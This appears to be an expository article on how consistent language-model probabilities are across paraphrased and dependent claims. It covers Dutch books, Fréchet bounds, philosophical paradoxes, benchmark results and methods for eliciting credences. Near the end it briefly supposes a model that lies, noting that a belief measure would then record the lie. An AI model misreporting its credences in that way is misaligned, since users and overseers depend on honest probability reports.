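# Joint probability and consistency across dependent and paraphrased claims in language models

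## What it means for a language model's probabilities to be consistent

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to estimate probabilities, such as how likely it is that a bill will pass or that a sentence in a summary is true. The laws of probability constrain how the answers to related questions can fit together. Ordinary training does not force a model to satisfy these constraints, so its answers can be inconsistent even when each looks reasonable alone. Researchers measure how inconsistent models are and look for ways to correct their probabilities or to train models that need less correction.

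Suppose a user asks a model, in three separate conversations, how likely it is that Denmark will beat Norway in a football match next Saturday, that Norway will lose to Denmark, and that both will happen. If the model answers 0.6, 0.55 and 0.33, its probabilities are inconsistent regardless of how good the teams are, because all three questions are about the same outcome.

A *claim* is a statement that is true or false, and two wordings express the same claim when they are true in exactly the same circumstances. "Denmark will beat Norway" and "Norway will lose to Denmark" are paraphrases in this strict sense. A model's *credence* in a claim is the probability it assigns to the claim being true (whether models have credences at all, or only produce numbers when prompted, is a question for later). The *marginal probability* of a claim is its probability taken alone, and the *joint probability*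 of a set of claims is the probability that all of them are true together. Because the two sentences about Denmark and Norway express one claim, their joint probability equals that claim's marginal probability. A consistent model would therefore give the same number for the first sentence, the second sentence, and both together.

The 0.33 may have come from multiplying 0.6 by 0.55. Multiplying is the right rule for claims that are *independent*, meaning that learning that one is true leaves the probability of the other unchanged. A coin toss in Lima is independent of the match, so a credence of 0.6 in a Danish win and 0.5 in heads gives 0.3 for both. The two claims about the match are not independent, because learning that Norway lost to Denmark settles whether Denmark beat Norway.

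The probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true is a *conditional probability*. The usual formula divides a joint probability by a marginal one:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}, \quad \text{if } P(B) > 0.$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to Norway's goalkeeper being injured and 0.16 to his being injured and Denmark winning, it should assign 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 to Denmark winning given that he is injured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a dispute over whether this formula defines conditional credence or states a requirement on it. The second reading is the useful one for language models, because a user can ask for the conditional probability separately and get an answer that violates the requirement, such as 0.7.

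One claim *entails* another when the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "Denmark will beat Norway" entails "the match will not end in a draw", so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first.

All of these requirements follow from *coherence*. A set of probabilities is coherent when a single probability distribution could produce them all. Such a distribution gives a weight of zero or more to each of the mutually exclusive ways things could turn out, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a claim is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true. No choice of weights can give the same claim both 0.6 and 0.55, so a model that assigns it both is incoherent. Coherence doesn't require a probability for every claim. On the version of the requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bruno de Finetti, among others, it only has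 to be possible to extend the existing credences to a full probability assignment without changing any of them. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which values on some sentences of a formal language extend to a probability on all of them.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

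A language model already computes probabilities, and it is tempting to read its credences straight off them. That would be a mistake. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability in light of the tokens so far. The probability of generating a whole string $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the product

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1 \ldots w_{t-1}).$$

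A sentence's generation probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so extra words can never raise it and nearly always lower it. Twenty tokens at 0.5 each give a probability of about one in a million, and forty give about one in a trillion. A long true sentence can therefore have a far lower generation probability than a short false one. Credence can also fall as a sentence grows, because adding a second claim can only keep or lower the probability that everything in the sentence is true. But that fall depends on what the extra words assert, whereas padding lowers the generation probability without asserting anything new.

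Averaging the log-probability per token is the usual correction for length, but it doesn't fix a second problem, which *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Different wordings of the same answer share a fixed total of probability, so a rare wording of the right answer can get a lower probability than a common wording of a wrong one. For example, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

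The competition does not always change the model's answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that, on a multiple-choice question, competition cannot have changed the model's choice if the probability on strings outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the leading option has 0.5, the runner-up 0.3 and unlisted strings 0.1, giving the whole 0.1 to the runner-up raises it only to 0.4. This result applies only to which option ranks first, and does not justify treating 0.5 as the model's credence in that answer.

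A claim and its negation must have credences that add up to 1. Their generation probabilities add up to less than 1 if any other string of the same length has positive probability, because all strings of that length share a total of 1. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, build a proof on this mismatch. They add that every logical truth should have probability 1, but a distribution over strings cannot assign 1 to all of them. They also note that a chain of valid deductions loses generation probability at each step, although a valid step should not lower the probability. They conclude that a model whose affirmations follow its string distribution must make logical errors. The arithmetic is right, but how much it proves about a given model depends on whether that model's string probabilities are a fair measure of what it takes to be true.

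In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that the probability of a model generating a claim is not its probability that the claim is true. Their example is a coin with a known 0.6 bias towards heads. A model that continues a story about the coin reproduces how often people write "heads". A model that must guess the next toss as accurately as possible should always say "heads", so its generation probability for "heads" should be 1. Only a model that is asked for the probability of heads has reason to write 0.6. Adding up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning would not solve the problem, because someone would have to decide where "probably heads" belongs, and even a perfect sum would measure how likely the model is to *assert* the claim. Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state the probability in its output. They concede that these stated probabilities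 are often poorly calibrated, but they see this as a defect of current models that training can reduce, not a defect of the method.

### A Dutch book

Suppose that a model, asked in two sessions, gives 0.6 to "Denmark will beat Norway" and 0.6 to "Denmark will not beat Norway". What is so bad about that? The traditional answer treats a credence as a price. A credence of 0.6 means that 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true. A bookmaker sells the model both tickets:

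| | Denmark wins | Denmark does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on a Danish win, bought for 60 cents | gain of 40 cents | loss of 60 cents |
| Ticket against a Danish win, bought for 60 cents | loss of 60 cents | gain of 40 cents |
| Both together | loss of 20 cents | loss of 20 cents |

The model pays 1.20 dollars for a pair of tickets that is certain to pay one dollar, so it loses 20 cents. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets like this, each fair according to the model's own probabilities, that together guarantee the model a loss. If both credences had been 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the model for 80 cents, and the model would again have lost 20 cents.

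According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, any set of prices that breaks the probability axioms allows some book of this kind, and a converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955, shows that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. De Finetti introduced the word "coherent" for credences that are safe in this way, and his theorem also underlies the methods for finding the best book against a large set of claims.

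The Dutch book is better understood as proof that the model's two probabilities are inconsistent. The lost money is not the real fault, because the model is not actually betting and could refuse the tickets. If the bookmaker took the other side of both bets, the model would even be certain to gain 20 cents.

One can also make the case without bets. Each credence is scored by its squared distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. However the match ends, the pair 0.6 and 0.6 scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, while the pair 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The incoherent pair is further from the truth in every possible case, a pattern the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as accuracy dominance.

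### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. Calibration is whether they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which the model gives 0.7 turn out true. Accuracy is how close each claim's probability is to the truth. A model can do well on one of these and poorly on another.

Coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 1 to a Norwegian win, 0 to a Danish win, 0 to a draw, and 1 to "the match will not end in a draw". These probabilities are coherent, so no bookmaker can build a Dutch book against her (a set of bets that guarantees she loses money). But if Denmark wins, she was certain of the wrong result. Coherence permits many different opinions, including unreasonable ones, and Bayesians disagree about whether rationality requires anything more of a starting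 opinion.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give inconsistent probabilities. Suppose he answers 0.5 to everything, and for each match we ask him about six statements: Denmark wins, Norway wins, the match is a draw, and the negation of each. Exactly three of the six are true whatever the result, so he is perfectly calibrated on this set, and his probabilities for each claim and its negation add up to 1. But his probabilities for the three outcomes add up to 1.5, even though only one can occur. A bookmaker can therefore sell him a one-dollar ticket on each outcome for 1.50 dollars in total and pay back only one dollar.

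In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" missed adding up to 1 by 0.064 on average, which is fairly good. But its probabilities for the three labels, asked about separately, added up to 1.14 instead of 1. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, did worse on the negation test. It missed by 0.293 when the researchers read the probability off the first token of its answer and by 0.122 when it stated a probability in words, so some of the incoherence comes from how the probability is obtained. With the first-token method, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

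Li and colleagues also found that coherence and calibration overlap. Exactly one of three labels applies, so the probabilities for single labels should average one third. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is both incoherent and miscalibrated. A calibration test on Jev's multiple-choice answers would have missed this error, because those probabilities always add up to 1.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) had seven current models estimate the probability of a claim directly, and then in pieces: how likely a hidden fact is (such as whether a news source is careful), and how likely the claim is given each state of that fact. The weighted average of the pieces should equal the direct answer. Within every model, larger gaps between the two went with larger errors against the known true probability, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that part of this correlation is inevitable,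 because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. Answers can easily agree and still be wrong, however. The most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average gap of 0.08 on the log-odds scale (about 2 percentage points near 50%) but an average error of 0.34.

### Where inconsistency does damage

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and a reader who relies on all of them needs their joint probability, which generally can't be calculated from the separate probabilities alone. Forecasts requested in separate sessions can contradict each other without anyone noticing, as when a model gives an event a higher chance of happening by June than by December. The risk is greatest in automated systems that act on a model's judgments or combine them. If software flags a report whenever the probability that it is false passes some threshold, incoherent probabilities can make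 the outcome depend on whether the programmer asked "is it true?" or "is it false?". When a system assembles a verdict from parts, any mismatch between the probabilities of the parts and the whole carries over into the verdict, and Potash found the largest mismatch on this kind of problem. When the records described the evidence only in words and the target claim was a conjunction of linked sub-claims, the average gap reached 0.64 in log-odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. On similarly worded problems with a single hidden cause, the same two models had gaps of 0.075 and 0.110.

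## How the joint probability follows from the separate probabilities

The separate probabilities of two claims do not fix the probability that both are true, but they do limit it. Suppose a model gives 0.8 to "Denmark will score" and 0.7 to "Norway will score". The joint probability cannot be above 0.7, because Norway scores in every outcome in which both teams score. It cannot be below 0.5 either. Denmark fails to score with probability 0.2 and Norway with probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one of them fails is at most 0.5, which leaves at least 0.5 for both scoring. In general,

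$$\max\big(0,\; P(A) + P(B) - 1\big) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min\big(P(A), P(B)\big).$$

These limits are called the *Fréchet bounds*. Maurice Fréchet derived them in 1935, and George Boole had anticipated them in 1854. No tighter limits hold in general, because the joint probability can equal either one. The table below divides the probability among the four *atoms*, which are the logically possible assignments of true or false to all the claims.

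| | Lowest joint | Independence | Highest joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams score | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Only Denmark scores | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Only Norway scores | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Neither scores | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

In every column, Denmark has a probability of 0.8 and Norway 0.7. In the left column the two teams never fail together, and in the right column Norway scores only if Denmark does. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.56, which is one of many coherent answers. An answer of 0.45 or 0.75 would be incoherent no matter how the two claims depend on each other.

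The same argument works for any number of claims. The joint is at most the smallest marginal, and it is at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities that the individual claims are false:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - P(A_i)\big)\Big) \;\le\; P(A_1 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } A_n) \;\le\; \min_i P(A_i).$$

The lower bound is useful when every claim is nearly certain. Twenty claims at 0.99 have a joint probability of at least 0.80, whatever the dependence between them. But for twenty claims at 0.95, the joint probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

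### Correlation, and why pairs are not enough

One way to put a number on the dependence between two claims is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, and take the correlation ρ between the two. The covariance is the joint probability minus the product of the marginals, and a claim with probability *p* has standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)P(B) + \rho\sqrt{P(A)\big(1-P(A)\big)P(B)\big(1-P(B)\big)}.$$

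For 0.8 and 0.7, the square root is about 0.183. A correlation of 0 gives the product, 0.56, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.65. A correlation of 0.9 would give 0.725, which is impossible because it exceeds the upper bound of 0.70. The largest possible correlation here is (0.70 − 0.56)/0.183, or about 0.76, and the smallest is about −0.33. A correlation of 1 would require the two claims to be true in exactly the same outcomes, so their probabilities would have to be equal. Anyone who puts a guessed correlation into the formula should therefore check the result against the Fréchet bounds.

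With three or more claims, the separate probabilities and the correlation of every pair are not enough to determine the joint probability. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the claims "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the two coins match" each have probability 1/2, and any two of them are independent. Multiplying gives 1/8 for all three, but the joint probability is 1/4, because the coins always match when both are heads. If the third claim is instead "the two coins differ", each claim still has probability 1/2 and every pair is still independent, but the joint probability is 0. Multiplying is correct only under *mutual* independence, where no combination of the claims changes the probability of any other.

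### What an added claim costs

The joint of a set does follow exactly from the conditional probability of each claim given all the claims before it:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,\cdots\,P(A_n \mid A_1 \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } A_{n-1}).$$

Adding a claim to a set multiplies the joint probability by the new claim's probability given that all the earlier claims are true. This factor is at most 1, so adding a claim never raises the joint probability. The factor depends on how the new claim relates to the earlier ones.

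Adding a paraphrase of a claim to a list doesn't change the joint probability, because the paraphrase has a conditional probability of 1 given the original claim. If a model assigns 0.6 to "Denmark will beat Norway", a list of ten wordings of that claim has a joint probability of 0.6. Multiplying the ten probabilities as if the claims were independent would give about 0.006.

Real rewordings are often slightly off. "Ms Berg will win the election" and "Ms Berg will become mayor" are *near-paraphrases*, meaning that they could differ in truth, but only in a few unlikely circumstances. She might win and fall ill before taking office, or lose and get the post because a court disqualifies the winner. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to her winning, 0.69 to her becoming mayor, and 0.03 to exactly one of these being true. The sum of the two marginals counts every outcome in which both are true twice,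 and every outcome in which exactly one is true once. Hence

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \frac{P(A) + P(B) - P(\text{exactly one})}{2} = \frac{0.70 + 0.69 - 0.03}{2} = 0.68.$$

Multiplying the marginals gives 0.48, which is far too low. But the small differences add up over a long list. With ten rewordings, each with a 0.02 chance of being false while the original claim is true, the joint probability could fall from 0.70 to as little as 0.50.

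The joint probability of independent claims is the product of their separate probabilities. Twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, have a joint probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The joint probability falls below one half at the fourteenth claim, even though each claim is likely to be true on its own. For twenty independent claims to have a joint probability of 0.95, each would need a probability of about 0.997.

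Adding a claim that the set already entails leaves the joint probability unchanged, just as adding a paraphrase does. For example, if a list includes "Ms Berg will win with over 60% of the vote", adding "Ms Berg will win" has no effect. Several claims can also entail another together. "Ms Berg will win" and "if Ms Berg wins, the city will build the tram line" entail "the city will build the tram line", though neither does so alone. Adding the stronger claim to the weaker one does change the joint probability. If a win has probability 0.70 and a win with over 60% of the vote has probability 0.25, the joint probability falls from 0.70 to 0.25. The product of the two, 0.175, is again too low.

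Contrary claims are at the other extreme, because they cannot be true together. "Denmark will beat Norway" and "Norway will beat Denmark" might each have probability 0.4, and multiplying would give 0.16, but the joint probability is 0. A list of a hundred claims also has joint probability 0 if it contains one contrary pair, however probable the rest are. Checking pairs does not catch every such conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example with three claims about height. The first is that Jane is taller than Martha, the second that Martha is taller than Karen, and the third that Karen is taller than Jane. Any two are compatible, but all three are not. If a model gave each claim 0.7, the lower Fréchet bound would require a joint probability of at least 0.1 for something impossible, so the three answers would be incoherent.

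### Claims that share a source

Most long lists of claims are somewhere between paraphrase and independence, often because the claims share a source, such as one newspaper article or one witness, and are likely to be right or wrong together. The source's reliability is then a *latent variable*, an unobserved fact that makes the claims depend on each other.

Suppose a source is reliable with probability 0.8. Each of its claims is true with probability 0.98 if the source is reliable and 0.6 if it is not, and once we know which kind of source it is, the claims are independent. The marginal probability of each claim is

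$$0.8 \times 0.98 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.904.$$

For ten claims together, we work out the joint separately for each kind of source and then take the weighted average:

$$0.8 \times 0.98^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.6^{10} = 0.6537 + 0.0012 \approx 0.655.$$

Multiplying the marginals gives 0.904¹⁰, or about 0.36. This is wrong because it averages over the two kinds of source separately for each of the ten claims, as if each claim had its own source. The next table shows the same calculation claim by claim.

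| Claims already granted | Probability that the source is reliable | Probability of the next claim | Joint including the next claim | Independence product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.930 | 0.840 | 0.817 |
| 2 | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.739 |
| 5 | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.718 | 0.546 |
| 9 | 0.997 | 0.979 | 0.655 | 0.364 |

Each true claim is evidence that the source is reliable, which raises the probability of the next one. By the tenth claim the conditional probability is almost 0.98, the rate for a source known to be reliable, so each further claim lowers the joint probability by only about 2%. A false claim has a much larger effect in the other direction. If the first claim is false, the probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.8 to 0.17, and that of the next claim being true falls to 0.66.

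The correlation between any two of these claims is only about 0.27, but over ten claims it nearly doubles the joint probability compared with independence. Estimating such dependence is harder in practice, when the 0.8, the 0.98 and the 0.6 are not given.

### Believing each claim and believing them all

Many people reason with beliefs and not with numbers, and then it seems natural that someone who believes each claim on a list should believe the whole list. Two well-known paradoxes count against this. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, discusses both. The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox in 1959:

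1. A fair lottery has a million tickets, and exactly one will win.
2. For each ticket, the probability that it will lose is 0.999999.
3. It is rational to accept a claim that is this probable, so it is rational to accept "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose", and so on to the last ticket.
4. If it is rational to accept two claims, it is rational to accept their conjunction.
5. It is therefore rational to accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts the first premise.

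The preface paradox is Makinson's own, from a short note of 1965 that he wrote as a graduate student:

1. An author has checked every statement in her book and rationally believes each one.
2. She knows that books like hers contain mistakes, so she also rationally believes that at least one of the statements is false.
3. If it is rational to believe each of several claims, it is rational to believe that they are all true.
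4. It is therefore rational for her to believe both that all the statements are true and that at least one is false.

The probabilities in both stories are coherent. The probability that the first *k* tickets all lose is 1 − *k*/1,000,000, which falls steadily to 0 as *k* grows. This equals the lower Fréchet bound because no two tickets can both win. In the book, 300 independent statements with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.05, so the author can consistently give each statement 0.99 and give about 0.95 to the book containing a mistake. The contradiction appears only when she believes every statement she finds highly probable and also believes every conjunction of those statements.

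Kyburg replied by giving up or restricting the conjunction rule, and he called insistence on it "conjunctivitis". Makinson concluded in 1965 that it can be rational to hold beliefs that one knows to be incompatible, and in 2012 he treated this conclusion and Kyburg's as complementary. Kyburg objected to the alternative of accepting only certainties because it would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

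Other philosophers want to keep as much of the rule as they can. Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, surveys their attempts and cites Hannes Leitgeb's argument that dropping the rule creates serious problems of its own. One compromise is to believe the conjunction unless its probability falls below the threshold for belief. That seems right, but applying it requires already knowing the joint probability, so it cannot replace the calculation.

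Clermont keeps the rule and gives a conjunction the lowest degree of belief of any of its parts, which he can do because his degrees of belief are not probabilities. Belief in a claim and belief in its negation may add up to less than 1, with the rest left uncommitted when evidence is thin. The rule does not help with a model's stated probabilities, because for probabilities the minimum is the upper Fréchet bound and is correct only in the most favourable case. In the lottery, it would give "every ticket will lose" a probability of 0.999999. Clermont avoids this result because he applies the rule only to uncertainty due to missing or poor evidence and uses ordinary probability for random processes.

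Makinson proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule whose possible error we can calculate. By the Fréchet bound, for example, if two claims each have probability 0.99, their joint probability can be as low as 0.98 but no lower. He also describes a weaker rule that is always safe, which lets us conjoin two claims if the evidence makes one of them certain. Otherwise, a high probability for each claim does not justify believing all of them.

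### Whether models infer "probably both"

A simpler version of the lottery's bad inference goes from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both". If "probably" means a probability of at least 0.5, this is invalid, since two claims at 0.6 can have a joint probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on this inference and twelve others. A typical prompt states that Savir will probably be at the party and that Ashwin will probably be at the party, and asks whether it is true that both will probably be there. The correct answer is no. Half the prompts instead ask whether the conclusion is false, so the correct answer is yes. The models answered 42.8% of all the prompts for this inference correctly, which was their lowest score on any of the thirteen inferences and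 below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The average covers very different models. The table gives results for six of them on questions without negation. The last column is a control, since "probably A and B" does entail "probably A" and a model should accept that inference.

| Model | Rejects "probably both" for two people at one event | Rejects it for one person doing two things | Accepts "probably A" from "probably A and B" |
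|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 100% | 82–95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.5% | 56.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 95% | 94% | 23–66% |
| Qwen3 14B | 100% | 4% | 90–98% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Gemma 3 1B accepts everything. GPT-5.4-mini rejects the bad inference nearly every time, but it also often rejects the good one, so much of its success may come from a bias towards answering "no". Hasan and colleagues found such biases in most of the models. To measure them, they scored each model on questions whose answer is yes and on questions whose answer is no, and kept the lower score. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above one half on this measure across the whole benchmark.

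The drop between the first two columns of results is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Hasan and colleagues treat the two wordings as logically the same, which they formally are, but in the one-person version Savir attends the event and gives a presentation. If the presentation is at the event, giving it almost guarantees attending, so the joint probability is close to the probability of the presentation, and "probably both" is a sensible conclusion. Some of the models' "errors" may reflect this dependence. The prompts that ask directly whether it is probable that both will happen raise a similar doubt, because the premises don't settle the answer. If "probably" means 0.9 in each premise, the joint probability is at least 0.8. Neither doubt excuses the models that also accept the inference for two unrelated guests.

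The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it and scored the first token of the answer. The results therefore apply to immediate answers, and a model that works through the problem first may do better.

### Why a story that hangs together can still be improbable

A detailed story whose parts support each other feels likely to be true. Philosophers call this mutual support "coherence", but the same word is also used for the requirement that a set of probabilities come from a single distribution. Calling the mutual support *fit* avoids confusing the two.

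*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) shows that fit cannot simply mean that each claim becomes more probable given the rest. Suppose that all and only students like to party, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people are both students and in their eighties. Take the claims that a murder suspect is a student, likes to party, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim is certain given the other three, but if five of 10,000 possible suspects are students in their eighties, the probability that all four claims are true is only 0.0005.

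Joint probability is not a good measure of fit either. In another of Olsson's examples, witnesses to a robbery name suspects. The table below compares three pairs of reports, assuming five suspects who each have a 0.2 probability of being the robber. "Overlap" is the probability that both reports are true divided by the probability that at least one is. The last column gives the joint probability divided by the product of the marginals, a measure Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999.

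| Reports | Joint | Overlap | Shogenji's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Steve" and "Steve" | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" from both witnesses | 0.6 | 1 | 1.67 |
| "Steve, Martin or David" and "Steve, John or James" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 |

The true joint probability is the product of the marginals multiplied by Shogenji's ratio. The ratio is 1 for independent claims and about 1.8 for the ten claims from the shared source. But a large ratio can go with a small joint probability. Two reports that say it was Steve have a higher ratio than two reports that say it was one of three men, but they are a third as likely to be true because they assert more. Shogenji suggested comparing only sets whose marginals have the same product, and among those a higher ratio does mean a higher joint probability. Olsson replies that this restriction interferes with the measure itself, because if the product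 is 0.9, the ratio cannot exceed 10/9.

Adding an explanation to a set of claims can make them fit together better, but it can't make the larger set more probable than the original one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this argument, by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield, with the claims "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly", which fit badly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin. The argument holds as long as the evidence stays the same. If a third person reports that Tweety is a penguin, the new report can make the other two more credible, and all three claims given three reports may then be more probable than the first two claims given two reports.

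Agreement between sources can therefore raise the probability of a claim, by an amount that depends on how reliable and independent the sources are. Suppose a witness names Steve with probability 0.6 if he did it and 0.2 if he did not. If the prior probability that Steve did it is 0.2, one such witness raises it to 0.43, and two who have not conferred raise it to 0.69. If the second copies the first, the probability stays at 0.43. If the witnesses speak independently but are as likely to name Steve when he is innocent as when he is guilty, it stays at 0.2 however many agree. Olsson proves that this also holds for pairs of reports with different contents.

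Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, compares two independent witnesses who say the same thing with one witness who says it twice. Only the independent witnesses provide extra support, so the amount of support depends on more than what the reports say. Huemer had earlier argued that agreement provides no support if no witness is credible alone. He withdrew the argument because it assumes that the reports are independent of each other given whether the claim is true. If the second witness is more likely to agree with a true report than with a false one, two reports that provide no evidence separately can provide evidence together.

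The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises later theorems by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann and by Olsson. The theorems show that no measure of fit guarantees that a better-fitting set of reports is more probable, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Huemer disputes the theorems' assumptions. Computer simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that better-fitting sets are still usually more probable on almost all the established measures.

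The story's prior probability still matters. Olsson mentions two independent witnesses who both report that a dog died of witchcraft. If the prior probability of that is one in a million, and the witnesses are as reliable as the ones who named Steve, their agreement raises it to about nine in a million.

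## Asking a model for a probability and checking that it survives rewording

Every calculation so far has started from a given probability, such as 0.6 for a Danish win. Getting such a number from a language model requires an *elicitation* method, a procedure that turns the model's output or internal state into a probability. The four common methods can give different numbers for the same model and claim, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

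### Four ways to obtain a number

The simplest method is to ask for a number. The user writes "What is the probability that Denmark will beat Norway?", the model replies with a number *x*, and the estimated credence is

$$\hat{c}(A) = x.$$

For an open question, the model answers first, and the user then asks how likely that answer is to be correct. This assumes the model can assess its own uncertainty and express it accurately as a number. Dixon (2026) points out in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that a printed "70%" may instead reflect rounding or a habit of following instructions.

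A user who can see the model's token probabilities can ask whether the claim is true and compare the two possible replies:

$$\hat{c}(A) = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}.$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.48 and "False" 0.12, with the rest on other tokens, the estimate is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. This assumes that the model's tendency to agree with a claim matches its credence. The assumption can fail, as in Wagner and Abend's example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that has learned to be right as often as possible would always reply "True" to "the next toss will be heads", so the estimate would be 1 instead of 0.6.

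The user can also ask an open question *k* times, group the answers by meaning, and count the number *n* that express the claim:

$$\hat{c}(A) = \frac{n_A}{k}.$$

If 12 of 16 sampled answers to "Who will win?" name Denmark, the estimated probability of a Danish win is 0.75. This estimate assumes that the model gives each answer in proportion to its credence in that answer, which *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) calls *sampling faithfulness*. The assumption cannot hold at every *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. A model that says "Denmark" 60% of the time and "Norway" 40% of the time at the standard temperature of 1 will say "Denmark" 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and every time at 0.

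The fourth method doesn't use the model's answer at all. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. A typical probe takes the activations **h** at the end of a claim and computes

$$\hat{c}(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}.$$

Researchers choose the weights **w** and the offset *b* so that the probe separates claims they have labelled true or false. They can also train a probe using a consistency requirement instead of labels. They assume that the probe has found the model's own distinction between true and false, and that this distinction carries over to new claims. But the probe might have found something that only correlated with truth in the labelled set, such as how familiar a claim is.

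No single method did best in every comparison. Li and colleagues found that Qwen's stated numbers for a claim and its negation came closer to adding up to 1 than its first-token probabilities did. But when Dixon added up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning on 200 records of market commentary, the most probable category was correct in 88.5% of cases, compared with 81.5% for the same model's stated numbers. The phrase probabilities still needed correction. In a separate simulation where the right probabilities were known, the spread of the raw phrase probabilities had almost no correlation with how uncertain the model should have been. After calibration on other cases, the correlation was 0.74.

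### Whether the numbers are beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to define a model's credence by its tendency to agree. They start with the probability that the next token is "yes" after "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim. This is too low, because the model might also agree by saying "indeed" or "sure", so they add up the probabilities of all affirmative replies and call the total as(p). That is still too low, because some probability goes to replies that avoid the question. They therefore add up the probabilities of all replies that deny the claim, ds(p), and define the credence as

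$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

Counting only "yes" and "no" is a practical approximation, and its accuracy has to be checked for each model. Replies like "I am quite sure that p" are left out to keep open the question of whether a model's expressed certainty matches its credence.

A credence defined in this way can be incoherent, because the values for a claim and its negation come from different prompts and nothing in the definition makes them add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard a mismatch as a failure of rationality, but only in some models. They argue that a model trained only to continue text has no beliefs and no obligation to be coherent, because its goal is to match text that contains contradictions. Further training that rewards truthful answers can, in their view, give it both. They also restrict the definition to what they call revealed belief, so if a model lies,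 the ratio measures the lie.

Matta and colleagues instead treat credence as a hidden quantity that each method is meant to measure. On their view, inconsistent numbers show only that the model's credences are incoherent, that the method misreports them, or both. The dispute is mainly about the second possibility. Hofweber's definition largely rules it out, because if the ratio is the credence, an incoherent ratio is an incoherent credence.

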